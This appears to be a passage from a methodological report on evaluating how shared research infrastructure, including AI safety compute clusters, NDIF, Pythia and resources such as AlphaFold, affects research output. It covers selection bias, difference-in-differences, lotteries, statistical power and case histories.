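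Both citation analyses compare only papers that exist, so funders can't use them to tell whether a cluster made additional papers possible. If free GPUs allow a struggling group to publish its first paper, and other researchers cite it five times, the cluster has added to the literature and lowered the average number of citations per paper.

### Why controls leave the selection effect

Chen and colleagues warn that their estimates are associations and shouldn't be read as causal, because of the selection effect. Adjusting for institution and topic doesn't remove this effect, as an invented example shows.

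Suppose that 160 teams each write one paper, all on the same topic, so that topic can't explain any difference between them. Half of the teams are strong and half are ordinary. A strong team's paper gets 20 citations and an ordinary team's gets 10. Papers from leading universities get 4 more because readers notice the name. Papers that used a certain cluster get 2 more because the experiments are better, and this is the cluster's true effect. A panel that is fairly good at spotting strong teams decides who may use the cluster.

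| University | Cluster access | Strong teams | Ordinary teams | Average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Yes | 45 | 15 | 23.5 |
| Leading | No | 5 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Other | Yes | 15 | 5 | 19.5 |
| Other | No | 15 | 45 | 12.5 |

An evaluator who compares all 80 teams that have access with all 80 that don't finds averages of 22.5 and 13.5. This gap of 9 is more than four times the true effect.

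Part of that gap arises because leading universities won most of the places, so the evaluator controls for institution, which means comparing teams only with others at the same kind of university. The gap is now 23.5 − 16.5 = 7 at leading universities and 19.5 − 12.5 = 7 at the others. The two estimates agree perfectly, which looks reassuring, but they are both wrong. At either kind of university, 75% of the teams with access are strong, compared with 25% of the teams without it. A strong team gets 10 more citations regardless, so

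estimated effect = 2 + (0.75 − 0.25) × 10 = 7.

If the evaluator could see which teams were strong, the problem would disappear. Strong teams at leading universities average 26 citations with the cluster and 24 without it, and the difference is 2. But nobody has a column in a spreadsheet for how good a team is. The nearest thing is its track record. Say that 80% of strong teams have a good record and so do 20% of ordinary ones, who were lucky or had a famous co-author. Among teams with a good record at the other universities, 12 of the 13 with access are strong, compared with 12 of the 21 without it. That is 92% against 57%, and the estimate becomes

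2 + (0.92 − 0.57) × 10 = 5.5.

The figure is the same for teams with a poor record and teams at leading universities. Three rounds of sensible work have lowered the estimate from 9 to 7 to 5.5, which is still well above the true value of 2.

Chen and colleagues' estimate changes in a similar way. Among 2,077 papers with fuller author information, a tenfold increase in capability was associated with a gain of 3.13 percentile points. Controlling for the authors' earlier citations, team experience, institutional visibility and collaboration pattern reduced this to 2.74. Controlling for whether they had released code or data reduced it to 2.65. These small reductions are mildly encouraging because they suggest that reputation accounts for little of the association. But the panel in the example responded to something the records only partly captured, and a real panel learns things about a team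 from reading proposals that no database contains.

Selection can also make a comparison of users with non-users understate a program's effect. Strong groups with their own GPUs may never apply to a free cluster, and a program may deliberately favour groups that have none. Without the program, its users would then have written less-cited papers than non-users did. Evaluators have to work out the direction of the error for each program from its rules.

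Adding controls doesn't always improve an estimate. A cluster might lead a team to take up a topic that attracts more citations, and an evaluator who compares papers only within topics would remove that part of the cluster's effect along with the selection bias. Similarly, Chen and colleagues entered code and data releases separately because releasing them may be a feature of the project rather than something that came before it.

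### Universities with large machines

Managers of general research computing have made comparisons of this sort for much longer. *Assessing the value of advanced computing infrastructure for supporting research* (Snapp-Childs, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) reviews the best-known ones. In 2010, Apon and colleagues looked at which American universities had a machine on the Top500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Their data ran from 1993, when 49 universities were on the list, to 2009, when 100 were. Universities with a machine on the list published more peer-reviewed papers and won more grant money.

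Snapp-Childs and colleagues call the study a breakthrough, and it did connect computing to outcomes when most centres reported only usage. But a university that wins more grants can use the money to buy a bigger supercomputer, and it will also publish more papers whether or not the supercomputer helps. The same problem affects a more recent approach that Snapp-Childs and colleagues describe, which relates a university's research spending and the number of PhDs it awards to the speed of its computers and the cost of its computing staff.

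Following up Apon's work with current data would be difficult. By November 2024, the list had only 15 systems that American universities had paid for and owned, and the machine in last place had cost about $5 million to buy. Comparing 15 institutions with everyone else would mostly mean comparing very rich universities with less rich ones. It would also be of little use to a funder deciding whether to buy a university lab eight GPUs.

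The other claim concerns XSEDE, the predecessor of the ACCESS program. Von Laszewski and colleagues suggested in 2021 that papers produced with XSEDE's machines received more citations than similar papers produced without them. Snapp-Childs and colleagues find this intriguing but report significant shortcomings, above all in data availability and replicability. They had no obvious motive to be harsh, since the first and fourth authors had worked under XSEDE's NSF funding.

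Even a perfectly replicable analysis would have the problem in the invented example, because XSEDE awarded its time through an allocation process and the "similar" papers came from researchers who hadn't been through it. Any finding that papers from the CAIS cluster are cited more than other safety papers would have the same problem.

### The AlphaFold database

One possible way around this is to compare users of two related resources, since they have all at least shown an interest in the same thing. AlphaFold, an AI system from the company DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. Running it takes substantial computing power and expertise, so DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory published a free database of predictions for millions of proteins. Biologists can look up a shape without running AlphaFold, much as NDIF's users can study a large model without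 hosting it.

In *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego (2025) compared 659 papers that cite the database with 13,049 that cite the original AlphaFold paper. They first compared the papers' subjects, using software that sorts papers into topics by the words they contain. Papers citing the database focused more on drug discovery, the mechanisms of disease, and large molecular complexes, while those citing the AlphaFold paper focused more on machine learning and protein prediction itself.

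For other outcomes, they paired each of the 659 papers with one from the larger group published in the same journal and year or, if there was none, in the same year and subject category.

| Average per paper | Cites only the database | Cites only the method | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 7.7 | 8.0 | 0.67 |
| Organisations | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.03 |
| Citations | 7.0 | 4.5 | 0.70 |

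Only the difference in the number of organisations is hard to explain by chance. Romasanta and colleagues tentatively suggest that the database reduces the need for institutions to pool their expertise and equipment. A few highly cited papers could account for the seemingly large difference in average citations, since the median paper in each group had one citation.

The suggestion about collaboration is plausible, but the way the groups were formed counts against it. To keep them distinct, Romasanta and colleagues set aside every paper that cites both the database and the method. They began with 3,310 papers citing the database, so they excluded

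3,310 − 659 = 2,651,

which is 80% of them. The 659 are the unusual minority whose authors credited the database and left out the method behind it. The excluded papers averaged 5.6 organisations, the same as the papers that cite only the method. If the database made collaboration less necessary, one would expect to see some sign of it among these 2,651 papers too, although Romasanta and colleagues didn't match them by journal and year.

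The difference in subjects could also arise because people who develop prediction methods cite the paper about the method, while people who need the shape of one protein cite the database where they found it. These researchers would have worked on different subjects even if the database had never existed. Romasanta and colleagues also note that Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, which is not among the largest producers of research, had the most papers citing only the database. They take this as a hint that the database helps institutions outside the elite. Masaryk had 45 of these papers, about 7% of the group, so the citation habits of one or two productive labs could be enough to put it first.

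They describe the study as exploratory and acknowledge that their matching ignores funding and author seniority. Other researchers have looked for AlphaFold's causal effects with designs that don't depend on citation choices. The matching approach is still useful for describing how two groups of papers differ, takes few resources, and would suit AI safety tools. NDIF could compare papers that used its servers with papers that used the NNsight library on local machines, and see whether the first group studied larger models or came from smaller institutions. It would need records other than citations to tell the groups apart, since both cite the same paper.

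### What interpretability research changed

Funders of interpretability tools presumably hope that the resulting research will be useful to people outside the field. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tried to measure this for NLP. They defined the research broadly, including both interpretability and "analysis", meaning any work that aims to understand more deeply how language systems behave.

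"From Insights to Actions: The Impact of Interpretability and Analysis Research on NLP" analyzes a citation network of 185,384 papers. The network contains every paper from two leading NLP conferences, ACL and EMNLP, from 2018 to 2023, and the papers connected to them by citation. Conferences assign accepted papers to subject tracks, so the study trained a classifier to predict the track for papers from elsewhere. The classifier identified interpretability and analysis papers with 78% accuracy on one test set and 88% on another.

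To compare tracks without letting a few famous papers dominate, they used the citation success index:

index = probability that a random paper from track A has more citations than a random paper from track B in the same year.

The index for interpretability and analysis against machine translation was 57.1% in 2023; it would be about 50% if neither track had an advantage. Only the tracks on ethics and on large language models did better that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the track. Interpretability papers also ranked second for betweenness centrality, which measures how often a paper lies on the shortest chain of citations between two others. Papers with high centrality connect parts of the literature that would otherwise be further apart.

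Authors can cite a paper without doing anything differently because of it, and Mosbach and colleagues found that influential interpretability papers mostly receive background citations, the kind found in an introduction. They therefore looked at 456 papers from outside the interpretability track that Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, had labelled as highly influenced by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of these proposed new methods. They also found that 22 of the 50 most-cited papers from outside the track were strongly influenced by some interpretability work. They concluded that the leading papers in NLP acknowledge interpretability findings but aren't driven by them.

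Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most agreed that without interpretability findings, the previous five years of progress in NLP would have been slower but not impossible. This is an estimate of Y(0) for an entire field, which is harder to guess than Y(0) for one's own project. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues think that specialists may be better calibrated, or that outsiders may read only the best papers. In either case, the specialists' lower ratings are evidence that their answers weren't simply loyalty to their own subject.

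For AI safety, the main weakness is the set of papers the network started from. *From Insights to Actions* begins with two NLP conferences and leaves out papers first published at the large machine learning conferences, as well as the blog posts and forum articles where much of the work on models' internal mechanisms appears. TransformerLens and NNsight support that work. The measures also concern progress in NLP, which respondents could define for themselves, and a finding that improves translation systems may do nothing for safety.

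Even if tools produce interpretability research and that research influences the rest of the field, the tools themselves may have little influence on the field. Mosbach and colleagues' strongest evidence of influence concerns ten highly cited papers, whereas a tool's effect is the papers that would not have existed without it. If those ten would have appeared anyway, and the tool mainly added papers that few people read, its influence on the field could be close to zero. To rule that out, an evaluator would have to find out which papers the tool made possible and track their citations.

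## Natural experiments and randomised access

In a natural experiment, access to a resource varies for reasons unrelated to researchers' quality or plans. An evaluator can estimate Y(0), the outcome without the resource, from people who lacked access through bad luck or timing. This addresses the selection effect that remains in comparisons of published papers even after statistical controls. Sometimes a funder can create this variation by assigning access by lottery.

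### Three designs

#### Before and after, for users and non-users

Difference-in-differences compares how much two groups changed, rather than their final levels. In this invented example, some labs gained access to a cluster at the start of 2024 and others never did.

| Average papers per lab | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs that gained access | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Labs that did not | 2 | 3 | +1 |

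Comparing the groups in 2024–2025 suggests an effect of four papers, but the first group was already two papers ahead. Comparing the first group with its own past suggests three, but output was rising everywhere. Subtracting one change from the other deals with both problems:

effect = (7 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 2 papers per lab.

This is correct only if the average output of both groups would have changed by the same amount without the cluster, which is called the parallel trends assumption. The labs that gained access would then have gone from 4 papers to 5 without it. The groups can differ permanently in quality, but the estimate is biased if their output would have grown by different amounts. Labs often apply for computing time when they have just hired people or are about to start something ambitious. If these labs would have reached 6 papers anyway, the true effect is 1.

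Evaluators usually check whether the groups followed similar trends over several earlier years. If they didn't, the design is in serious doubt. Similar earlier trends make it more believable that the groups would have stayed parallel after 2024, but nobody can observe whether they would have.

Evaluators also have to decide whether "parallel" means growing by the same number of papers or by the same percentage. The second group's output grew by one paper, or 50%. If the first group would also have grown by 50%, it would have reached 6 papers, and the effect is again 1 instead of 2. The choice matters most when the groups' initial outputs differ greatly.

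#### Just above and just below a threshold

Suppose reviewers score applications out of 100 and everyone who scores at least 70 gets GPUs. Applicants who scored 71 are probably much like those who scored 69, since another reviewer could easily have reversed their order. A regression discontinuity design therefore looks for a sudden jump in later output at 70, which would be good evidence that the GPUs had an effect.

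This comparison is valid only if the score decides the award. If a program officer can move a favourite from 69 to 70, applicants just above and just below the cutoff differ in more than luck. The jump in outcomes at the cutoff also measures the effect of access only for borderline applicants. Applicants who scored 95 may have gained less because they had better alternatives, or more because their plans were more ambitious and needed the cluster more.

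#### Lotteries and staggered starts

If a program has 50 places and 100 acceptable applicants, it can draw lots. The winners and losers then have the same Y(0) on average, so the difference in their later output estimates the effect without any assumption about trends. The groups will still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate by how much.

In a staggered start, everyone gets access, but at randomly assigned times. Those who start later serve as the comparison group until they get access. The design can show what people did with earlier access, but it can't measure long-term effects because nobody is left without access once the last group starts.

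### Cell lines that changed hands

The best-known study of a shared research resource concerns biological resource centres, which store living materials such as cell lines, check that they are correctly labelled, and send them to any scientist who asks. Important materials are more likely to end up in these centres, so simply comparing them with materials held elsewhere would overstate the centres' effect. In *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, Furman and Stern (2010) identified three collections that had moved to the American Type Culture Collection, the largest such centre, for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. Two moved in the early 1980s because the institutes that kept them were short of money. The third began moving in 1994, after the scientist who ran it took a job elsewhere.

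The materials in these collections were first described in 108 scientific articles. Furman and Stern matched each article with a similar one from the same journal and year, and compared how annual citations to the two changed after the transfer. They treated the three years around each transfer separately, because some scientists heard about it early and some materials took two years to become available.

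Their first estimates separate the effect of moving the materials from differences between the articles that were unrelated to the move. The 108 articles got 112% more citations a year than their matches regardless of the transfer, and moving the materials added more than 70%. In a stricter version, which compares each article with its own past, the increase after the move was 125%. Across all versions, the increase ranged from 57% to 135%.

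Citations showed no clear upward trend in the nine years before the transfer, which supports the parallel-trends assumption. The gain in citations after the transfer was about 40% at first and over 125% ten years later. Furman and Stern also checked for displacement. If scientists had switched to the transferred materials from close substitutes, citations to the same authors' other articles should have fallen, but they rose.

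The gain was 116% for articles in lesser-known journals and 70% for those in leading ones, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. The statistical evidence for a difference is fairly weak, but Furman and Stern think that certification may matter more when a journal's name is a less reliable sign of quality.

The main limitation is that 108 articles moved in only three batches, two of them at nearly the same time. Another change in tumour research in the early 1980s could therefore have affected many of the articles together. The result still holds when any one collection is left out, and comparison with the matched articles should account for much of any field-wide change.

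Outsiders could already get these materials before the transfer, so the study measures the effect of better storage, checking and distribution, not the effect of the materials existing. For AI safety, the nearest equivalent would be a funded organisation taking over a software library that a few volunteers had maintained, or NDIF hosting a model that anyone could already download. If several tools changed hands because their founders changed jobs, someone could repeat the design almost exactly.

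### Engineered mice

Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, studied a change in the terms of access to genetically engineered mice. DuPont held patents on two methods of engineering them, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted mice made with either method had to get a costly licence and report to DuPont every year. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health signed agreements with DuPont that replaced these requirements with a one-page form and a small fee. The terms did not change for mice made with a third, more common method, called knock-out, so these served as the comparison group.

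*Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (American Economic Association, 2016) describes how a research team measured later research on engineered mice. Scientists who use an engineered mouse customarily cite the article that first described it, so the team used citations to that article to track research on the mouse. They linked 2,171 mice to articles published between 1987 and 1998, then looked at who cited each article and at the keywords of the citing papers.

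Research on any one type of engineered mouse normally becomes repetitive, with fewer new keywords each year. This decline continued for knock-out mice. After the agreements, new keywords became more frequent for Cre-lox and Onco mice, and most of the new citations came from researchers and institutions that hadn't worked with those mice before. Murray and colleagues also found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice, though a defender of the patents might have predicted one. The association's account gives the direction of these changes but not their size.

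For AI safety funders, this is useful evidence that cheaper access can change how much research is done, who does it, and which questions they ask. But a keyword that is new in research on one kind of mouse may already be common in other research. For example, a lab that had planned to study a disease in knock-out mice might have studied the same disease in Cre-lox mice instead when they became cheap.

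Such switching is a problem for difference-in-differences generally, because it affects both groups. Suppose that ten studies move from knock-out to Cre-lox mice and nothing else changes. Cre-lox gains ten, knock-out loses ten, and

effect = 10 − (−10) = 20,

although the total amount of research is exactly the same. Furman and Stern's check on substitutes was meant to catch this. An evaluator of NDIF would need a similar one, since researchers may move to a hosted model from another model that they would otherwise have studied.

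### Satellite images

In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) examined Landsat, NASA's long-running program to image the Earth by satellite. A private operator ran it from 1985 to 1995, charged $4,400 an image and prohibited sharing. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images for free. A typical study needed at least six images, so the cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

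Papers that used Landsat rose sharply after 1995, but that rise could have had many causes. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with far fewer good images than others, and Nagaraj and colleagues used this variation to isolate the effect of cheaper access. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across and split them at the median number of good images in 1985. The well-covered blocks were the treated group and the rest were the comparison group, because cheaper access should matter more where there were more images to buy.

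The average block had 0.15 Landsat papers a year. After 1995, that number tripled in well-covered blocks relative to the others. Highly cited papers increased sixfold, from a tiny base, and the chance that a block had any paper in a given year rose by about half. These figures compare blocks with each other and don't measure growth in Landsat research worldwide.

Well-covered blocks might have attracted more attention after 1995 for other reasons, such as the growth of Chinese science, but Nagaraj and colleagues got similar results when they left out China. They also compared Landsat papers with over 50,000 other papers on the Earth and environment, and found that the number of Landsat papers grew disproportionately.

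Most of the growth in Landsat papers came from lower-ranked universities and from outside rich countries. Papers by newcomers, with no author who had used Landsat when it was expensive, covered 3,982 places that no Landsat paper had studied before, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced author. Newcomers wrote more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place, and the places tended to be closer to where they worked.

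This is among the better evidence that access widens participation in research, but it is weaker than the evidence on quantity. Nagaraj and colleagues call their estimates of the diversity of places descriptive, not causal, because those estimates don't use the comparison between blocks. The price cut and the permission to share also came together, so the study can't show which mattered more. That distinction would be important for a compute program, because two groups can share an image but can't both use the same GPU hour.

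### AlphaFold

AlphaFold is in some ways closer to AI infrastructure. Its predictions became free to everyone in July 2021, so there were no refused applicants to study. Innovation Growth Lab (2025) analysed 5 million papers, patents and other records, and reported associations. Economists looking for causal effects have mostly compared proteins instead of researchers.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, point out that the predictions added little for proteins whose structures scientists had already determined experimentally. For the other 92% of proteins in their data, the predictions provided a large and unexpected amount of new information. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers on each, excluding papers that mainly reported a structure.

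Before 2021, solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers as unsolved ones, depending on the method of counting. Because this gap was so large, Hill and Stein assume that, without AlphaFold, the number of papers on each group would have grown at the same rate rather than by the same amount. The rates had been similar before AlphaFold. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to solved ones, and by 35% to 40% in 2024. If a protein with a moderately similar solved relative also counts as solved, the estimates fall to between 7% and 17%.

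Some other event in 2021 might have sent scientists towards unsolved proteins, so Hill and Stein checked which papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024 only about 2% of all the papers did, but the rate was about 50% higher among papers on unsolved proteins. They also looked for later effects and found no increase in laboratory tests of whether potential drugs bind to unsolved proteins. That estimate is imprecise, and three years may be too short for an increase to appear.

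Hill and Stein also tried a version of the threshold design. AlphaFold's database leaves out proteins with fewer than 15 amino acids, the units that make up a protein, so they compared short proteins on either side of that line. Their average estimate was that research on proteins with a prediction rose about 14-fold relative to research on those without one. They wisely put little weight on the size of this estimate, since the comparison used less than 2% of the data and the range for 2024 alone was therefore 2-fold to 200-fold.

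#### The newest evaluation

Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, dated June 2026, ask what happened to laboratory work on structures. They use the share of each protein that AlphaFold predicts with high confidence, which varies from protein to protein. Because well-predicted proteins tend to be ones that scientists already knew more about, they allow proteins with different histories to follow different trends after 2021. For a protein with full coverage, compared with one that had none:

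- newly deposited experimental structures of all kinds rose by 41%
- follow-up structures, for proteins that already had one, rose by 64%
- first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and those that appeared were concentrated near proteins that scientists had already solved.

Mohnen and Gans conclude that AlphaFold increased experimental work but shifted it towards familiar areas. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, seem to find the opposite. They tracked 245,396 structures and report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold's release.

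The two results come from different comparisons. Mohnen and Gans compare well-predicted proteins with badly predicted ones, so they would miss any boost that AlphaFold gave to all proteins equally. A study of the whole field over time would include that boost, but might also include the effects of other changes around 2021, such as better microscopes.

The same point helps reconcile the 41% with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of experimental structures kept growing at about its old rate. If scientists moved from badly predicted proteins to well-predicted ones, research on the well-predicted group would increase relative to the other, with little change in the total. This is only a possible explanation, but it shows why a funder shouldn't multiply a difference-in-differences estimate by the size of a field and call the result additional research.

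Yu's *The Impacts of AI at Scale* compares structural biologists with life scientists in other fields, and its result differs again from the earlier ones. The structural biologists published no more papers than before, though citations to their new projects rose by 10%. An evaluator who counted only papers per researcher would have missed the rise in citations and the shift in which proteins people studied. All of these AlphaFold studies are recent drafts, and the details may change.

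### Nothing comparable for AI safety

As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published a natural experiment or randomised trial measuring how an AI safety tool, compute program or model suite affected research. The same seems true of grants of AI computing more generally. NSF planned a descriptive evaluation of the NAIRR pilot, and METR's randomised trials were about AI coding tools, not shared research infrastructure.

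The studies of cell lines, mice, satellite images and proteins make it plausible that access to AI safety infrastructure has sizeable effects. They can't show how large those effects are, because a lab without free GPUs can often rent some, whereas there may be no substitute for a particular cell line.

### How many people a trial needs

Small numbers are probably the biggest obstacle to a good trial in AI safety. Statisticians express the size of an effect as d, the number of standard deviations by which it moves the average. (The standard deviation measures how much individuals vary.) With n people in each of two groups, the difference between their averages has a standard error of √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives

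n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 16/d² people per group.

The last column below assumes, for illustration, that labs' output over two years has a standard deviation of 3 papers.

| Effect, d | Labs per group | Labs in total | Extra papers per lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 800 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 128 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 50 | 2.4 |
| 1.0 | 16 | 32 | 3.0 |

A trial needs four times as many labs to detect an effect half as large. The CAIS cluster supported 63 projects in about its first nine months. If 63 applicants had entered a lottery for half as many places, the trial could have detected an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, but would probably have missed a smaller but still worthwhile effect.

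The trial needs more labs if some winners don't use their award. If only 70% use it, an effect of 0.5 on those who do becomes 0.35 on average, and the trial needs 131 labs per group instead of 64. If labs' output before the trial has a correlation of 0.7 with their output afterwards, adjusting for it roughly halves the number needed, from 64 to 33 per group.

Paper counts are skewed, so one very productive lab can distort an average. An evaluator could instead record whether each lab's proposed project produced a public result within two years. With 64 labs per group, a trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 65% in the share of projects that did.

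### What existing programs would allow

#### NAIRR and Isambard-AI

NAIRR's first round is an obvious candidate for a threshold study, since it was competitive and its call was for work on safe and trustworthy AI. An evaluator would need to know how many teams applied, how reviewers scored them and whether the scores decided the awards. None of this seems to be public. NSF presumably has the applications and could check its own files for the rest.

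Even with perfect records, the round was small. It made 35 awards. Suppose that an unlimited number of refused teams were available for comparison and all 35 winners were close enough to the threshold to use. The smallest effect that the study could reliably detect would then be

2.8/√35 ≈ 0.47.

In practice, perhaps a dozen teams on each side would be close enough, which raises it to about 1.15, a larger effect than most people would expect from an allocation of GPU hours.

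NAIRR has since supported more than 800 projects, so combining rounds is more promising. Ten rounds with 20 borderline teams on each side of the cutoff would give 200 per group and lower the detectable effect to about 0.3. The detectable effect would be somewhat larger in practice, because the evaluator also has to estimate how output rises with the score. Many of the projects would also be outside AI safety. The same approach might work for Isambard-AI, where every call has been oversubscribed.

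Refused teams can apply again or go to another program such as ACCESS. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, but it means the comparison would measure the effect of getting NAIRR time in a given round relative to whatever computing time refused teams found instead.

#### The CAIS cluster

CAIS limited outside access to Schmidt Sciences grantees, so some groups kept access and others presumably lost it. Comparing them as a natural experiment would not separate the effect of access from the effect of the grant, because the groups that kept access also had the grant.

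If CAIS reopened applications, a staggered start would give a cleaner comparison. CAIS has allocated cluster time in four-month periods, so it could approve a batch of projects and draw lots to decide which start now and which start in the next period. After four months, an evaluator could compare how far each group had got. This would test whether the cluster speeds up research, but it couldn't show whether the later projects would ever have happened without the cluster.

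#### NDIF

NDIF can't host every open model at once, which allows a different kind of staggered start. It could shortlist models that researchers want and add them in random order. The evaluator would count papers that examine each model's internal workings before and after NDIF began to host it, and compare those counts with the ones for models not yet added.

The random order is important. If NDIF added the most requested models first, it would favour models whose popularity was already rising, and the parallel trends assumption would fail. Popularity also fades as better models come out, so models at the end of the queue would be old by the time NDIF hosted them.

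Sample size is again the difficulty, because the unit is the model, however many people use it. With 12 models, six hosted early and six late, the trial could detect only effects above about 1.6 standard deviations. Effects that large may be possible for models so big that few academic groups can run them, since hosting could raise the number of papers from almost none to several. For models that fit on one good GPU, the trial would almost certainly be too small.

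A lottery among the 29 applicants to the European pilot, eDIF, would have avoided selecting users for their expertise, but it could have detected only effects of about one standard deviation or more. Pooling several such trials would be more useful than running any one of them.

#### Free software and open models

TransformerLens, Inspect and Pythia have no refused applicants, but an evaluator can follow the AlphaFold studies and look for research subjects that the resource helped more than others. TransformerLens, for instance, supports a list of models that contributors have extended over time. An evaluator could compare research on newly supported models with research on similar models that were added later. However, contributors have good reason to add popular models first, so the trends may well not be parallel.

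For Pythia, the comparison might be between research questions that need checkpoints saved during training and questions that don't. The result would be hard to interpret because EleutherAI published the suite in 2023, when interest in language models was growing quickly, and probably at different rates for different questions.

Funders can also randomise help with a tool instead of the tool itself. Suppose that a free training course goes to a random half of the people who ask for it, and that it raises the share who use the tool from 30% to 60%. If the course group then publishes 0.3 more papers each on average, and the course affected output only through use of the tool, the effect per additional user is

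0.3 / (0.6 − 0.3) = 1 paper.

This design needs a much larger trial. Only three people in ten change their behaviour, so the average effect is 0.3 times the effect on those people, and the number of participants needed rises by a factor of 1/0.3², or about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.5 on the people who changed would take around 710 people per group, more than most AI safety courses could recruit.

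### Objections to lotteries

A lottery that all applicants entered on equal terms would give scarce GPUs to worse projects, which is the most common objection to randomising access. Reviewers can limit this by deciding the clear cases themselves and drawing lots only among the rest. If 100 teams apply for 30 places, for example, the panel could admit the best 15, reject the weakest 45, and draw lots among the other 40 for the remaining 15 places. Reviewers are least reliable when judging the middle group, so choosing at random there loses little. Some funders, including the Swiss National Science Foundation and the British Academy, already draw lots among closely ranked proposals.

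A trial limited to the middle 40 projects can detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and it can't measure effects on the best 15, which may be the ones the funder cares about most. Repeating the lottery over several rounds would make smaller effects detectable, but would still leave out the best 15.

A more serious objection is that some AI safety research may prevent harm, so it seems wrong to withhold computing from it for an evaluation. But an oversubscribed program has to refuse some applicants anyway, and a lottery changes only which ones. If a program has idle machines, refusing applicants to create a comparison group would sacrifice research, so the evaluator should use a staggered start or no trial at all. An urgent project, such as a test of a model that is about to be released, can skip the lottery if the evaluator leaves it out of the analysis.

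A lottery also gives groups a reason to submit several mediocre proposals instead of one good one. A quality threshold and a limit of one entry per group should mostly prevent this. Groups that lose may stop answering emails, but this sort of problem should affect a computing lottery less than it affected METR's second trial, because papers and code are public and an evaluator can look for them without the groups' cooperation.

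Groups that lose the lottery may borrow time from groups that win, which would make winners and losers more alike and the estimated effect too small. Program managers can see some of this borrowing in their account records and can ask about the rest. Randomising access by department would prevent more of it but leave fewer units to compare, and AI safety has few departments.

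## Case histories and shared credit

A case history starts with a finished piece of research and traces the resources that went into it. Evaluators can use this method when they have no rejected applicants to study, as with free software and open models. They estimate Y(0), the outcome without the resource, by working out what the researchers could have done instead.

A careful case history begins by listing rival explanations for the result. The researchers might have built the resource themselves, or another group might have offered something similar. A company might have released the model or method that made the result possible. Interest in the topic might have been growing so fast that somebody else would have got the same result anyway. The evaluator then divides the research into steps and asks whether anybody could have completed each one using what else was available at the time.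 This requires checking dates, since a model released in 2024 could not have helped someone writing in 2023. The evaluator also considers how long each step would have taken without the resource, because many were possible but would have taken a year.

A case history can be convincing about one case. It doesn't show how often a resource matters, because evaluators tend to choose successes, and much of the evidence comes from the people who built the resource.

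### Pythia and its saved stages

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) compared its suite with the alternatives of the time by counting the checkpoints for whichever model in each suite had the fewest. Pythia had 154 for every model, while the minimum was 30 for GPT-Neo, 8 for BLOOM and 2 for OPT. This measure is reasonable for studies that compare model sizes, but it can understate a suite's usefulness for studies that need only one model.

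They also ran three case studies that, they wrote, "would not have been possible" with any earlier suite. The studies relied on different features of Pythia:

- **Gender bias.** They went back to a checkpoint 7% before the end of training, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining text, and trained the model again. It then made fewer stereotyped choices on a standard test. This required a late checkpoint and the exact order of the training text.
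- **Memorisation.** They asked whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it saw late in training. It isn't, and they mainly needed the order of the text to find this out.
- **Word frequency.** They asked when models start to do better on questions about things that the training text mentions often. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, this happened after about 65,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

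Only the word-frequency study needed a long series of checkpoints at several model sizes. For the other two studies, public data in a known order was at least as important as the checkpoints.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) provide a clearer case for the checkpoints in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They looked for circuits, the small parts of a model's internal computation that carry out particular tasks, at each checkpoint in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found that the components doing a task can change during training while the overall method stays the same. This matters for safety research because companies often keep training a model after someone has analysed it.

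Tigges and colleagues considered using other suites or training their own models. They chose Pythia because no other suite had checkpoints at so many sizes, and they left out OLMo, a newer family, because some of its checkpoints were missing at the time.

Training their own models would have been expensive for the researchers, and EleutherAI's records can be used to estimate the cost. The same approach can be used for two studies of smaller models. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) and *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) both follow features (internal patterns that often correspond to a recognisable concept) as they form and change during training.

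| Study | Sizes of Pythia model | GPU hours to train one of each | Time on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Features have life history* | 160 and 410 million | 3,570 | 5 weeks |
| *Tracking the Feature Dynamics* | 160 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion | 10,690 | 16 weeks |
| Tigges and colleagues | 70 million to 2.8 billion | 30,270 | 45 weeks |

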